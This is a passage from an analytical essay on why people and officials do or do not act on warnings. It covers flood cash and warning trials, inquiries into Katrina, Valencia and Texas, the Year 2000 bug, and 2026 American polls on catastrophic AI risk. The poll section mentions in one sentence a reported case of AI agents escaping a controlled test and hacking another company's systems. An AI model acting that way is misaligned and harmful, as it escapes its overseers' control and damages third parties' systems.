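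The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors that each study reports.

| Action before the flood | Without cash | With cash | Difference in percentage points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuated adults (Gros and colleagues) | 11% | 27% | 16 | 6 to 26 |
| Evacuated household members (Pople and colleagues) | 30% | 33% | 3.3 | 0.8 to 5.8 |
| Evacuated livestock (Pople and colleagues) | 17% | 21% | 3.9 | 1.9 to 5.9 |
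| Bought food (Pople and colleagues) | 38% | 42% | 4.1 | 1.4 to 6.8 |
| Took any action (Pople and colleagues) | 53% | 59% | 5.7 | 3.0 to 8.4 |

In the larger study, the cash raised the share of households that evacuated someone from 30% to about 33%, so roughly one more household in 30 did so. That is a relative increase of 11% or 12%, but only about 3 percentage points, compared with 16 points in the Red Crescent study.

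The effect of receiving the money was slightly larger than the 3.3 points. About 92% of the households selected for payment reported receiving a World Food Programme transfer, but so did 12% of the comparison group, a difference of 80 points. Dividing 3.3 by 0.80 gives an effect of about 4 points among households that received cash because they were selected, if their reports are accurate.

### How far to trust the two comparisons

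Neither study was randomised. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the larger study, called it a randomised control trial, but the final version says it was not. The larger study's design assumes that having a working bKash account was nearly random. That is plausible, because 97% of the people surveyed had access to some kind of digital wallet, and accounts can stop working after a change of SIM card or a few wrong PIN entries.

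But people who keep an account working may also be better organised, and so more likely to prepare for a flood. Recipients were slightly better educated, and the researchers had no records of either group's wealth before the flood. When they looked only at people with no schooling, which halved the sample, the effect on the number of preparations was no longer statistically significant.

Some households were not paid until July 30, after the water had peaked in most villages, so the money could hardly have helped them prepare. If recipients were simply better organised, these households should still have prepared more than the comparison group. They scored only about 0.02 standard deviations higher than that group on the study's index of preparations, while households paid on July 14 scored 0.08 higher. This suggests that the cash made a difference, though the gap between the two payment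 dates could be due to chance. But among households paid on July 14, those whose villages flooded later did not prepare more, even though they had more time to use the money.

The Red Crescent study has more serious weaknesses. The interviews took place nearly six months after the flood, and Red Crescent volunteers conducted them, so recipients were telling the organisation that gave them the money how they had used it. The researchers matched households partly on recent income and food spending at the time of that survey, both of which the cash could have affected. They also tested many outcomes, and found no significant difference in whether people protected their assets or took most other early actions. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in adult evacuation, which would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for ten tests.

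The larger study is the better guide to the size of the effect, although the two studies measured slightly different things. Red Crescent households had about two weeks to use the money before the water peaked, and they were asked specifically about adults. In the larger study, 70 of every 100 comparison households evacuated no one before the flood, and cash would have changed that for only 3 or 4 of them. In the Red Crescent study, 89 of every 100 evacuated no adults, and cash would have changed that for 16 of them.

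These figures measure how many people acted because they were given enough money for two weeks' food, not how many lacked the means to leave. In both studies, 91% of recipients spent at least part of the money on food. To leave, a household may also have needed a boat when none was for hire, or somewhere to keep a cow.

### Early cash against late cash

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Every village received a flood warning, and every household received cash, about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. The researchers varied only when the cash arrived.

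| | Early cash | Later cash |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal, 2022 | From two days after the flood peak | About six weeks after the peak |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Two days before the peak | About one month after the peak, or two months in some villages |

The cash in Nepal came too late to help anyone prepare for the flood's peak. In Bangladesh, some households had cash two days before the peak and others, chosen at random, had none, so the trial could have provided strong evidence on evacuation. But Christian and colleagues studied food and well-being, and do not report whether early cash changed what people did before the flood. They report only that 14% of all the households surveyed in Bangladesh and 2% in Nepal evacuated their homes.

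Early cash helped in other ways. A few weeks after the floods, when the other villages were still waiting for their money, households paid early scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and reported less depression and anxiety. Those in Bangladesh had also borrowed about $9 less. The other households mostly caught up once they were paid. Paying people early can be worthwhile even if it does not get anyone to leave. The trial cannot show whether a lack of money had kept people at home.

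A randomised trial in flood-prone parts of northeast Nigeria paid some households before a flood and others after its peak. The International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) reports that the households paid early took more steps to adapt before the flood. The others did not receive money until early November 2022, according to the committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, so the pre-flood comparison was between cash and no cash. The steps to adapt covered more than escaping the water. Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* says that the farmers paid early bought more animals and farm supplies and diversified their income by migrating for work.

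### Trials that supplied warnings

The main randomised trial of flood warnings is in Bihar, a poor and flood-prone state in India. *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (Jagnani and Pande, 2019) describes a design covering 319 panchayats, local councils that each govern two to five villages. When Google's forecasting system predicts a flood, it sends an alert to Android phones in all 319. A 2019 survey of flood-affected villages in Bihar found that only about one person in five used a smartphone. In 160 panchayats chosen at random, volunteers also spread the warning by loudspeaker, phone and door-to-door visits.

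The volunteers increased the number of warnings that reached people. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises a survey of 634 households after the 2022 flood season in *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. Households in villages with volunteers received 2.37 more alerts on average, an increase of 290%, which implies that households elsewhere averaged fewer than one. They were also 46.5% more likely to receive an alert before the water reached their area.

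More warnings seem to have led to more action, at least away from the river. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households in villages with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than inland households in other villages. People beside the river may need an alert less because they can watch the water rise. In *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*, Jagnani and Pande quote a farmer, Jogender Yadav: "The river herself tells us when she is coming." He had received no warning before his village flooded in 2022.

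The volunteers' warnings in Bihar appear to have prompted more households to act than cash did in the larger Bangladesh study. Inland households in Bihar were 42.8% more likely to act with the volunteers, while cash recipients in Bangladesh were 11% more likely to take any action, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. J-PAL does not say how many inland households acted without the volunteers, but the increase would be about 9 points if 20% did and about 21 if 50% did. The comparison is uncertain because the Bihar figure is an initial result for only some of the households, and the floods and the actions counted were different. The Bihar trial's registry entry still listed it as ongoing in September 2025.

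Earlier work by Google and Yale University in India also found a large effect. Fortune (2020) reported preliminary results in which receiving an alert doubled the chance of taking protective action. About 65% of the people warned took action, which implies that roughly a third of the others did, a gap of more than 30 points. If alerts mainly reached people with phones, differences in income or education may explain some of that gap.

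Information alone can get people to act when the action takes little effort. After households in a study in Mozambique received information about floods, more of them helped clear rubbish from drainage canals. IGC's *How information ahead of floods can improve climate resilience* reports that the share of photographs showing waste in and around the canals fell by 8 to 15%. Clearing a drain takes a few hours, whereas moving a family and its animals may require a boat, fodder and somewhere to stay.

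None of these results shows that persuading doubters works better than paying people. Many households in Bihar had received no alert, so they had no warning to disbelieve. The volunteers may also have done more than pass on the forecast. People who hear a warning over a loudspeaker can tell that their neighbors have been warned too, which could reduce the pluralistic ignorance seen in the smoke experiment.

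### Cash as a signal

Money can also change what people believe. A family that suddenly receives two weeks' food money from an aid agency may conclude that the agency expects a bad flood. In terms of the cost rule, the cash makes it easier to pay for leaving but may also raise the family's estimate of the chance of a flood. If it does both, more people will leave, and some of them may be people who could already afford to.

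The World Food Programme did not mention a flood when it phoned families to check their account details. Even so, recipients were 5% more likely than the comparison group to say they had received an early warning. Pople and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the information it conveyed.

The extra warnings probably explain only a small part of the result. Sixty percent of the comparison group reported a warning, so a 5% increase means about 3 more households in every 100. If being warned raised a household's chance of evacuating by as much as 20 percentage points, those 3 households would account for only 0.6 of the 3.3-point increase in evacuation that the study found. But cash could also have made people who had already heard a warning take it more seriously, and the study did not measure that.

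The Red Crescent study has the same problem, even though nearly everyone in it had been warned. The government had warned that the water was rising but had not said which places would flood badly. The Red Crescent paid people only in areas where it expected severe damage, so a payment gave families more specific information than the official warning did.

Two newer trials in Bangladesh include groups that receive a warning without cash. BIGD's *Improved Early Action Through Precise Targeting, Timely Cash and Early Warning* describes one with 8,000 households, in which 2,000 receive only a warning, 4,000 receive a warning and cash before the flood, and 2,000 receive a warning and cash afterwards. BIGD has not yet published its findings. The charity GiveDirectly planned a larger trial for 2026, covering more than 100,000 families. According to Rest of World, one group would receive about $85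 before a flood, a second would receive it afterwards, a third would receive only a warning, and a fourth would receive nothing.

Comparing households that receive only a warning with households that also receive early cash will show how much the cash adds, but not whether it helps by paying for evacuation, by making the warning more credible, or both. A trial could separate these effects by promising some households, before the flood, that they will be paid after it. The promise would show that the agency takes the forecast seriously without giving anyone money to hire a boat. If these households left as often as those given cash early, credibility would be the more likely explanation. The test would be imperfect because a family might borrow against the promise.

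### Why most recipients stayed

About two-thirds of the households selected for cash in the larger study evacuated nobody before the flood, and 73% of recipients in the Red Crescent study evacuated no adults. Some may have doubted the forecast and others may have needed more than $53, but many probably had good reason to stay.

River floods like the one in 2020 are slow, and they do far more damage to property than to people. The 2020 flood affected more than 5 million people in Bangladesh and killed 257, or roughly 1 in 20,000. The risk may have been higher for people who stayed, since those in the most danger may have left. Still, a family could reasonably have worried more about its belongings than its safety, because an empty house can be looted as well as flooded. Many of the cows in the Red Crescent study probably belonged to richer families, and a household looking after one could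 be held responsible for losing it.

Some families split up during a flood. When Yadav's village in Bihar flooded, he took the cattle to higher ground on a government barge while his wife stayed on the roof to guard their property. Researchers would have trouble classifying such a household in a survey that records whether a household left.

Money can also make it safer to stay. Idris Mollah, who farms on an island in the Jamuna, told Rest of World that he would use cash received before a flood to store food and strengthen his house for his family and his cow. With only a forecast, he said, he would talk to his family and neighbours and do what he could. Counting only the people who leave would miss this benefit.

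The share of households counted as leaving also depends on the period covered. In the larger Bangladesh study, 30% of the comparison households evacuated anyone before the water peaked, but more than half moved elsewhere between the flood and the survey about three months later. When a river rises over several days, a household can wait to see how high it gets and still escape, which is much harder in a hurricane or a dam failure.

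## What inquiries found about officials who were warned

Organisations that receive a warning face the same two barriers as households. Their leaders may doubt the danger, or they may lack the authority, plans, staff or budget to respond. An official's hesitation can also leave thousands of people without evacuation orders or transport. Most of the evidence on these decisions comes from official inquiries, whose investigators can demand private messages, discarded drafts and sworn testimony.

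### What officials knew before Katrina

Two congressional committees investigated the preparations for Katrina. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' report, concludes that Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, and New Orleans's mayor, Ray Nagin, had adequate warning 56 hours before the hurricane arrived. *Pre-Storm Evacuations*, a chapter of the Senate's report, gives a slightly different time for Nagin's mandatory evacuation order. The table combines the two timelines.

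| August 2005 | Hours from landfall | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 26, about 10 p.m. | 56 before | Officials have adequate warning, according to the House committee |
| Saturday 27, 9 a.m. | 45 before | Neighbouring Plaquemines Parish orders everyone out |
| Saturday 27, noon | 42 before | Nagin's staff start drafting a mandatory order |
| Saturday 27, 4 p.m. | 38 before | The state opens all motorway lanes to outbound traffic |
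| Sunday 28, 9:30 to 11 a.m. | 19 to 21 before | Nagin issues the mandatory order |
| Sunday 28, 10:11 a.m. | 20 before | The National Weather Service predicts "devastating damage" |
| Sunday 28, 5 p.m. | 13 before | The state closes the extra outbound lanes |
| Wednesday 31, 1:30 a.m. | 43 after | The federal government first orders buses for New Orleans |

Blanco and Nagin did not dismiss the forecast. On Saturday evening, Blanco told CNN that the storm could bring 15 to 20 feet of water into New Orleans and that people there would not survive it. On Sunday, Nagin said the surge would probably topple the levees, and he advised anyone staying in the French Quarter to have something to chop through the roof with. LSU Law's *Hurricane Katrina* therefore wrongly claims that no politician mentioned flooding when calling for people to leave. Zamore's similar point also needs qualifying, although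 many residents may never have heard these interviews.

The mandatory order took nearly 24 hours to prepare because the city had never issued one and had no draft ready. Staff had to decide whether to exempt hospitals, hotels and nursing homes, and how to enforce the order. Nagin also consulted lawyers about whether businesses could hold the city liable for lost revenue. A draft written in the spring would have settled most of these questions. But doubt also seems to have held Nagin back. On Saturday he was still telling residents that "things could change", and a mayor who was certain that the city would flood would probably not have let businesses' lost revenue delay him.

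The public may also blame officials for a false alarm, which gives them a reason to delay that households do not have. Larry Ingargiola, the emergency director of nearby St. Bernard Parish, called for people to leave on Friday night and later said Thursday might have been wiser. But Thursday was sunny, and he thought people would have accused him of "crying wolf". A mandatory order would also have closed three refineries, at a cost of more than $1 million each to shut down and another $1 million to restart. Robert Latham, who ran Mississippi's emergency agency, said that local officials understood how serious the storm could be, but had already been through two or three evacuations and had to get re-elected. In terms of the cost rule, such an official loses votes over a false alarm, while other people bear most of the loss from a flood.

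The evacuation of Plaquemines Parish suggests what an earlier order might have achieved. The parish's sheriff estimated that 97 to 98% of residents left, while its emergency director estimated 93%, and only three people died there. Deputies also went door to door to find people who needed help. The order may account for only part of the difference from New Orleans, because Plaquemines extends into the Gulf of Mexico and its residents had more reason to leave.

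### The missing buses

Before Katrina, officials expected 100,000 to 150,000 people to remain in the New Orleans area because they could not or would not leave. In its emergency plan, the city stated that about 100,000 residents had no transport and promised special arrangements for them. According to *Pre-Storm Evacuations*, the city's health director drafted agreements with the railway company Amtrak, the local transit authority and the school board to evacuate these people. Nobody signed any of the agreements, and only Amtrak saw its draft. In June 2005, the city's security director, Terry Ebbert, halted the work because hurricane season had begun, saying, "You can't go to war still drafting your plan."

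The transit authority owned 372 buses, each with room for 40 people and their luggage, and employed 650 drivers, of whom about 100 volunteered for evacuation duty. If each volunteer had made three trips, they could have moved about 12,000 people out of the city, roughly as many as were sheltering in the Superdome when the hurricane arrived. With a driver for every bus, the figure would have been about 45,000. The transit authority offered its help on both Saturday and Sunday, but the city's emergency director, Joseph Matthews, declined because he had identified no shelters to send people to. Photographs of flooded buses became a symbol of the failure, but an evacuation also needed drivers and destinations.

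State and federal officials had known about the shortage of drivers since a planning workshop in July. Louisiana's transport department had been responsible for organising evacuation buses since April, when its secretary, Johnny Bradberry, signed the state's new emergency plan. He later told senators, "we put no plans in place to do any of this." He had wrongly assumed that it was the National Guard's job. His case fits neither barrier well, since he did not deny the danger and had the authority to start planning. Blanco asked the federal government for $2.5 million towards the evacuation but did not ask it for vehicles.

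Ebbert believed that most of the 100,000 people left behind had chosen to stay. *A Failure of Initiative* reports that a state lawyer drew a similar conclusion from the roughly 250,000 vehicles that remained in New Orleans. The count is weak evidence, because many of those vehicles may have been second cars of families who had already left. An official who takes a hurricane seriously may still fail to find drivers for residents if he wrongly believes they want to stay.

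Being unprepared may also make officials less willing to warn the public. In *Katrina* (Sandman, 2005), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman argues that unprepared authorities should give stronger warnings because they won't be able to rescue people. Instead, he says, they tend to play down the danger, because a dramatic warning invites questions about why they have no plan. Sandman was writing ten days after Hurricane Katrina made landfall and was guessing at what officials had thought. Events in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, offer his argument some support. The parish president never ordered a mandatory evacuation for most of the parish, and said he lacked the "resources to enforce" one. No parish that did order one raised that problem.

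### Doubts about the forecast

Michael Brown, the director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), appears to be the clearest case of an official who disbelieved the warnings, but his own accounts conflict. Bayesian Investor quotes him as saying that over the weekend "we thought it was a typical hurricane situation" and expected the water to drain fairly quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Former FEMA Director Sidesteps Katrina Blame* (2006), however, he testified that he had phoned President Bush hours before landfall to warn of "a catastrophe within a catastrophe". In a later account in Government Executive, he said that by Thursday the whole agency was "exceptionally worried" that Katrina would resemble Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm from a 2004 planning exercise.

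These accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown had an interest in each. Saying the storm had seemed ordinary helped excuse a slow response, and saying he had raised the alarm shifted responsibility to others. He also told the House committee that he knew from the Pam exercise that the levees might fail. The first federal order for buses came nearly two days after landfall, which suggests that the agency had not prepared for a flooded city, but the reason could have been disbelief or poor planning. Fox News (2015) reports that Marty Bahamonde, the first FEMA official to reach New Orleans, thought all levels of government had failed "to understand the magnitude of the situation".

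Some journalists doubted that the Weather Service's Sunday bulletin was real. It predicted that most of the New Orleans area would be uninhabitable for weeks, that at least half of well-built houses would lose roofs and walls, and that water shortages would "make human suffering incredible by modern standards". Williams (2005), who was about to anchor NBC's coverage from New Orleans, recalls in *Predicting disaster* that the language was so extreme that his producers in New York were "concerned that it wasn't real". He reported the bulletin by phone on that evening's news but worded it very cautiously. Bay News 9 says that some national news organisations took it for a hoax.

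NBC's staff already believed that a dangerous hurricane was coming, since they had sent a team to cover it, but they doubted that the bulletin was genuine. They could have checked by calling the Weather Service. Some of the vivid wording was standard text that forecasters had prepared in advance for a hurricane striking Tampa Bay. NBC's caution probably stopped few people from leaving New Orleans, because the state had already planned to close the extra outbound lanes late that afternoon. Still, the episode shows that an accurate warning can lose credibility because it sounds so alarming.

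### Floods in Valencia and Texas

On October 29, 2024, floods in the Spanish province of Valencia killed about 230 people. The regional government sent an alert to mobile phones at 8:11 p.m. By then at least 155 of the victims had died, according to a reconstruction from court records in El País' *Los 12 meses de investigación judicial sobre la dana* (2026).

The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has concluded that the alert could have gone out nearly three hours earlier. El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* (2026) reports that Jorge Suárez, a senior emergency official, suggested sending an alert at about 5:20 p.m. and had written a message telling people to get to higher ground immediately. The alert system was working and needed no approval from the national government. *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) reports that Suárez testified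 that the delay was due to a debate over confining people indoors and to changes in words that seemed too Catalan. Officials also consulted government lawyers. Those responsible for the language changes said they took only minutes, so the other discussions probably took up more of the time.

The regional government said in its defence that national agencies had not told it how serious the flooding would be. But messages in the court file show that at 11:32 a.m. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, told the region's president, Carlos Mazón, about the danger at the Poyo ravine, which later overflowed. Senior officials had therefore been warned that the ravine might flood, though they may not have expected hundreds of deaths. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) also reports that the town of Catarroja received weather warnings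 on October 25 and 28 and activated its flood plan before the disaster, according to its mayor.

In October 2026, the judge found clear signs that some deaths in the district of La Torre could have been avoided if Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, had done their jobs. She found that they had misunderstood their own powers and that there were mistakes in the drafting of the alert. The alert advised people to avoid travelling, but someone in a ground-floor flat could follow that advice and still drown. The judge believed that advice to go upstairs could have saved lives in La Torre if it had gone out before 8:57 p.m., according to elDiario.es' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026).

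These conclusions are provisional. Pradas and Argüeso are under investigation, and no court has convicted them. The region's high court twice refused to open a case against Mazón because it found no solid basis for attributing a crime to him. The investigation will continue into 2027.

In Kerr County, Texas, a flood on the Guadalupe River in the early hours of July 4, 2025 contributed to at least 135 deaths across the region. The Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., which gave the Hunt area about 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage, according to a federal audit described in Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood*. Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, had only 26 minutes. The auditors complained that averages hide dangerous differences between places, and the average of these two times is 66 minutes, just above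 the agency's 65-minute goal. Forecasters repeatedly phoned the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office between 3:38 and 4:42 a.m. without success.

At Camp Mystic, a summer camp near Hunt, 25 campers and two counsellors died. KSAT's *State investigators issue final Camp Mystic report detailing cascading failures* (2026) reports that investigators for the Texas Legislature found that nobody except the camp's director, Richard Eastland, was likely to have been watching the weather that night. Eastland called his son for help shortly after 3 a.m., nearly two hours after the warning, and died trying to rescue campers. The camp had no compliant written emergency plan. It had taken away counsellors' phones without giving them radios, so they could not receive the warning or call for help.

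Eastland may have known about the 1:14 a.m. warning and underestimated it, but the investigators could not ask him. The camp could have cheaply fixed the problems with its phones and written plan before the summer, and it may not have done so because its operators thought a deadly flood was unlikely. Lawmakers say they have since addressed all but one of the deficiencies at the camp. But *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that a bill to require minimum training for Texas emergency coordinators failed, although the state's emergency chief had repeatedly recommended it.

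### Hindsight and selection

Investigators know what happened, so they can pick out the important warning more easily than officials could at the time. The 11:32 message about the Poyo ravine stands out because the ravine later overflowed. That afternoon, officials in Valencia were also worried about the Forata dam and the River Magro. To judge fairly what those officials should have known, investigators would have to consider every alarming message they received that day, and similar messages from days when nothing happened.

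Inquiries also cover a biased sample of warnings, because governments rarely investigate a disaster that did not happen. LSU Law argues that if the levees had held, politicians would have called the Katrina evacuation a success, as they had after earlier storms. New Orleans had gone 40 years without a hurricane flood, and an official who delayed during one of the quieter storms in those years may have made the same mistake as Nagin, but no congressional committee investigated it. Case reports can show how a failure happened, but not how often the same behaviour is harmless. Sandman therefore thinks the public should forgive officials who sometimes guess wrong about an evacuation, but not those who guess right and then act half-heartedly.

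Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by relying on records made before the outcome, such as Suárez's notes, instead of later testimony like Brown's. They can reduce selection bias by comparing organisations that faced the same danger, as the House committee did with Plaquemines and New Orleans. Santos (2026), in *TAKEAWAYS*, notes that the Texas investigation covered only Camp Mystic. A study of every camp on the river would give better evidence of whether written plans and radios save lives.

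### The Year 2000 bug

Organisations acted on warnings about the Year 2000 bug. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, debts or delivery dates. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide finding and fixing the fault. There were few serious failures when January 1, 2000 arrived.

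People still disagree about whether the danger justified the expense. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy did much less and also had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs international suppliers had already made. Both sides can accept that the fault was real, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch programs fail. They disagree about how much damage would have followed if organisations had fixed programs only after they broke.

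The quiet New Year is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the bug would cause a disaster if nobody repaired it, and that repairs had a 90% chance of preventing one. With repairs, a quiet New Year was certain if the bug was harmless and 90% likely if it was dangerous, so seeing one should have lowered their estimate of the danger only to 47% (0.45 / 0.95). If nobody had made repairs, and a dangerous bug had left only a 10% chance of a quiet New Year, the same outcome would have lowered the estimate to 9%.

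Both barriers were unusually low. A test on an office computer could convince a doubtful manager, and most organisations could pay programmers to repair their own systems. The deadline was also fixed, so nobody could put off the work by arguing about when the danger would arrive.

### Choosing which warnings to heed

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R.P. Eddy tried to identify in advance the people whose warnings deserve attention. Their book *Warnings* (2017) calls these people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. It proposes 24 signs to look for in the warning, the officials who receive it, the person who gives it and the critics. A Cassandra worth listening to is a proven technical expert who works from data and feels personally responsible for preventing the disaster. Other signs include an event that has never happened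 before, officials who each expect somebody else to act, and critics who say that now is not the time.

In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey tested the 24 signs on the warnings about Bernard Madoff, the financier whose investment fund was an enormous fraud. He judged that ten signs supported the warnings, eight did not and six were unclear. The people giving the warnings scored highly, but the warnings and their critics scored low, so the method would have given a correct warning somewhat low priority. McCluskey expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of his scores, which is a problem for a method meant to guide officials. He kept arriving at "a firm 'maybe'" when he tried the method on several other warnings.

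McCluskey's broader objection is that many people who resemble the book's Cassandras are wrong. One chapter praises an analyst who predicted the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. McCluskey says that thousands of similarly competent people warn about particular companies, and that as an investor he ignores most of them because their good warnings are too hard to tell from their bad ones. The book briefly covers failed warnings, in which it includes the Year 2000 bug, but mainly studies warnings that came true.

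Suppose 1,000 experts issue warnings and 10 are right. If nine of those 10 worked from data, a book about the 10 would find that 90% had done so. Whether this helps identify correct warnings depends on how many of the other 990 also worked from data.

| Wrong experts who also work from data | Experts with the sign | Of those, right | Chance that an expert with the sign is right |
|---|---|---|---|
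| 30% (297 of 990) | 306 | 9 | 2.9% |
| 90% (891 of 990) | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |

In the first row, the sign nearly triples the chance that a warning is right, while in the second it makes no difference. Someone who reads only about the 10 successes cannot tell which row describes the real world. Signs based on how officials and critics react are especially doubtful, because officials also ignore warnings that deserve to be ignored.

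The book's chapter on Japan's 2011 tsunami contains a more useful comparison. Several people had warned that coastal defences were inadequate because planners had overlooked evidence from a tsunami in 869. At least one of them persuaded the owners of a nuclear plant, which survived, while the Fukushima plant did not have enough protection. Because the danger and the evidence were similar, differences between the people or organisations could help explain why one warning worked. McCluskey could find only that the person who succeeded seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

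A proper test would collect warnings as experts issue them, score each one before anyone knows the outcome, and count how many come true. Even a weak sign could then help investigators decide what to look into. If a warning has a 2.9% chance of being right, a $1 million investigation that would prevent half of a $1 billion loss has an expected benefit of $14.5 million. McCluskey suspects that the book's main goal is a government office for unusual warnings. He thinks the office would be cheap enough to be worth trying, though he doubts it would make much difference.

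## What polls show about belief in catastrophic AI risk

Some AI researchers and company heads warn that advanced AI could escape human control or kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People can't evacuate from such a danger, so for most people protective action would mean something like pressing for a law, backing a candidate or joining a campaign for slower development. Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether they believe such warnings, but much less often whether they think they can do anything in response.

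### Four polls from September 2026

AI was prominent in the news in September 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for slower AI development.

Four national polls that month found widespread concern. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll of adults.

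| Poll | Date in September 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16 to 18 | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Reuters and Ipsos | Four days ending on the 20th | Slowing down AI development | 55% good, 13% bad |
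| Quinnipiac | Published on the 30th | Future AI threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. According to Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, these people think AI could destroy humanity "one day", so some may have been thinking of the next century. The 17% who thought destruction almost certain were far more pessimistic than Hubinger, although his estimate covers only a decade. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the poll as a sign of how strongly people dislike AI, not as a guide to the real risk. That seems a fair reading of the 17% in particular, because someone angry about AI may pick the most alarming answer.

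Many of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll who were concerned about human survival may not be worried about AI escaping control. When asked to choose, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. So at least 40% of Americans were concerned about human survival but did not name autonomous AI as the greater worry. Some may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

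Party made only a modest difference to belief in the danger. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. Party mattered more to views on the pace of development. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. President Trump has dismissed the warnings, but most of his voters still see a risk, so he has influenced them less than one might expect from the partisan gap before Hurricane Irma.

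Some people who believed in the danger did not support a pause. Forty-eight percent of the Politico sample said that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue. At least 15% of the sample must have seen a moderate risk or worse without choosing a pause. Some of them may expect large benefits from AI, and others may think a pause would fail or let China take the lead.

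Polls also show more support for a temporary, conditional stop to AI development than for a permanent one. Very few people in the CBS News poll wanted AI development stopped altogether. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% preferred to slow down.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. This makes a lack of information, which kept many people in New Orleans from leaving before Katrina, a less likely explanation for inaction on AI risk, although people can follow a news story without understanding the danger. The news had little visible effect on general attitudes toward AI. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is within the margin of error.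 Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

### What "concerned" means

A person who tells a pollster that they are concerned about extinction may never think about it again. A YouGov poll found that 18% of respondents were very concerned, and 28% somewhat concerned, that AI might end the human race. Soon afterwards, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that people might have been reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt, and tried to separate these meanings.

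In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults online and asked about probability and worry separately. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within the next 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. In an earlier YouGov poll, which set no time limit, 44% thought extinction was very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% answered a little or not at all.

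People can believe a risk is real without worrying about it every day, so measuring daily worry can understate belief. Most people who buy fire insurance, for example, seldom think about fires. But a lack of worry can help explain why people put off acting, since a danger that never comes to mind gives them no reason to act this week.

Expecting AI to do more harm than good overall was more closely related to people's worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may worry more about problems they feel able to adapt to. If so, some people may worry little about extinction because they see nothing they could do about it. The poll did not test this, and a general expectation of harm may predict worry because it covers many separate concerns.

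Another problem is that pollsters often combine mild and strong answers. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 Americans surveyed in the summer of 2025 were concerned about losing human oversight of AI. That total includes 31% who were extremely concerned, 27% who were very concerned and 27% who were somewhat concerned. A headline writer could accurately report 85%, 58% or 31%, depending on which answers they counted.

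The polls do not clearly show whether belief in AI catastrophe has grown. Concern about human survival appears to have risen from 46% in the 2023 YouGov poll to 73% in Quinnipiac's poll. But the share who think extinction is likely appears to have fallen, from 44% in the YouGov poll to 27% in a June 2026 survey of registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The pollsters used different questions and samples, so neither comparison is reliable. Measuring the trend properly would require a pollster to repeat the same question over several years.

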